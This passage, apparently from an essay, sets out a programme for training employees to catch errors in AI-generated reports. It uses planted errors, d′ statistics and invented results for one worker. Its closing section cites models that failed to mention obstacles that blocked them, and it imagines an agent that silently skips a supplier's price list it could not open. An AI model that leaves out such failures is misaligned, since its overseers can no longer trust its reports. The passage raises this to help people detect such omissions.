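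2. **Test everyone.** Each employee reviews 80 pages in two hours, of which 20 contain an error. She accepts or rejects each page and marks what is wrong. The price lists are available, but she decides when to open them, and emails keep arriving as they would on a normal day. Afterwards she learns that there were 20 faulty pages and estimates how many she caught.
3. **Train half of them.** A random 30 employees practise for two hours on other pages. They note what they expect, read the page, decide, and then learn whether they were right and what gave the error away. An error that most people miss comes early, so that they see their own limits, as in the more promising driving courses. The trainer also explains automation bias and says how often the chatbot makes a serious error in real use.
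4. **Test everyone again.** The second test uses new pages. Different employees get the sets of pages in a different order, so that a hard set doesn't look like a loss of skill.
5. **Plant errors at work.** For three months, the employer plants an error in 2 of every 100 reports for both groups and reveals it once the employee has decided.
6. **Retest after three months.** Everyone reviews a third set of pages. The 30 employees who had no training then get it.

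The untrained group matters because the tests and planted errors also give people practice. If both groups improve equally, the two hours of training made no difference.

Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The statistic d′ measures the first part. The table shows invented results for one trained employee.

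| | Faulty pages accepted (of 20) | Sound pages rejected (of 60) | d′ | c | Faulty pages caught | Faulty pages she thinks she caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 6 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 10 | 12 |
| Just after | 5 | 6 | 1.96 | 0.30 | 15 | 18 |
| Three months later | 7 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 13 | 18 |

Training halved her overreliance, and she rejected no more sound pages than before, so she did not simply become more suspicious. Three months later she has lost part of the gain, but she still thinks she catches 18 errors out of 20. That estimate is now five too high, up from two. An employer that measured only skill would see a modest success. Judging by all the columns together, she probably needs more practice and is unlikely to ask for it.

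If she had become more suspicious but no more discerning, as Ruth did, she would need more help telling pages with errors from pages without them, and more examples of alarming errors could make things worse. If her d′ stayed high in the tests but she missed most of the errors planted at work, the cause would more likely be her workload than a lack of skill.

### Why a few planted errors prove little

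An employer might prefer a quicker test with only five faulty pages, but it would often rank a better checker below a worse one. Someone who catches 75% of errors in the long run has a 24% chance of catching all five and a 10% chance of catching two or fewer. Someone who catches only half has a 19% chance of catching at least four.

The usual approximation for the noise in d′ is

standard error of d′ = √[ H(1 − H) ÷ (W × h²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (R × f²) ]

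H and F are the hit and false alarm rates, as before. W and R are the numbers of faulty and sound pages, and h and f are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). The true d′ usually lies within two standard errors of the measured value.

For the employee's result just after training, 20 faulty and 60 sound pages give √(0.093 + 0.049), or about 0.38. With 5 faulty pages out of 80, it would be about 0.64, and the approximation is poor with so few faulty pages. With 40 out of 80, it would be about 0.35, only slightly better than with 20, because having fewer sound pages makes the false alarm rate less certain. Making a quarter of the pages faulty is therefore nearly as informative as making half faulty, and it distorts people's expectations less.

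Even with 20 faulty pages, her measured d′ of 1.96 could mean a true value anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.7. The rise from 1.28 and the later fall could both be chance. Her employer shouldn't promote her, discipline her or remove her second reader because of these scores.

The average for 30 people is much steadier. If they all changed as much as she did, the plausible range would be about 0.5 to 0.9 for the initial gain and about 0.1 to 0.5 for the later loss. But some people would gain more than others, which would widen these ranges somewhat, and the comparison with the untrained group would add more noise.

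The errors planted at work are also more useful for judging a team than for judging one person. An employee who reviews 100 reports a month sees only six planted errors in three months. Thirty employees see 180 between them, and if they catch 70%, their true catch rate is probably between 63% and 77%. That is precise enough for the employer to notice if the team starts catching only half. To measure false alarms the same way, the employer also has to include some reports that a specialist has confirmed to be sound.

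### When the lessons go out of date

Skills fade, as those from the phishing lessons did within months, and nobody has shown that people keep what they learn about AI errors for three months. An employer can test staff after three months to decide when to repeat the practice. The interval in the programme is only a reasonable starting point, and if staff have lost nothing by then, the employer could wait longer.

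A new model may also make different mistakes, as the purchasing employee's new agent did. If her firm keeps testing her with the old planted errors, she could score well and still miss the new ones. Each new model therefore needs a new collection of errors, which takes more work to build as models improve and serious errors become rarer. If 2% of reports contain a serious error, a specialist who checks 100 of them has about a 13% chance of finding none. Checking 300 would turn up six on average.

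Errors that people invent for a test may also be easier to find than the ones a good model makes. A specialist who alters a figure tends to choose an error that looks wrong once a reader notices it. The errors that remain in a new model may look exactly like correct work, or leave no trace on the page. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

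Suppose an AI agent can't open one supplier's price list, compares the other three and writes a report without mentioning the problem. The employee could check every figure and find nothing wrong. She would notice the omission only if she knew how many suppliers to expect or looked at the agent's activity log. A trainer could prepare people for this by taking a report that does mention such a problem, deleting that sentence and seeing whether anyone asks about the missing supplier. The traffic-light signals that helped physicians in Lahore might not catch the omission either, if the models that rate the report are given only the finished text.

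People have to relearn which errors to expect with each new model, but some habits can remain useful. An employee can write down what a report should contain before she opens it, and keep spot-checking one report in twenty. But if 2% of reports contain an error, she will find one only about once in every 1,000 reports, so she and her colleagues would have to pool their counts to notice within a few months that a new model was less reliable than the last.
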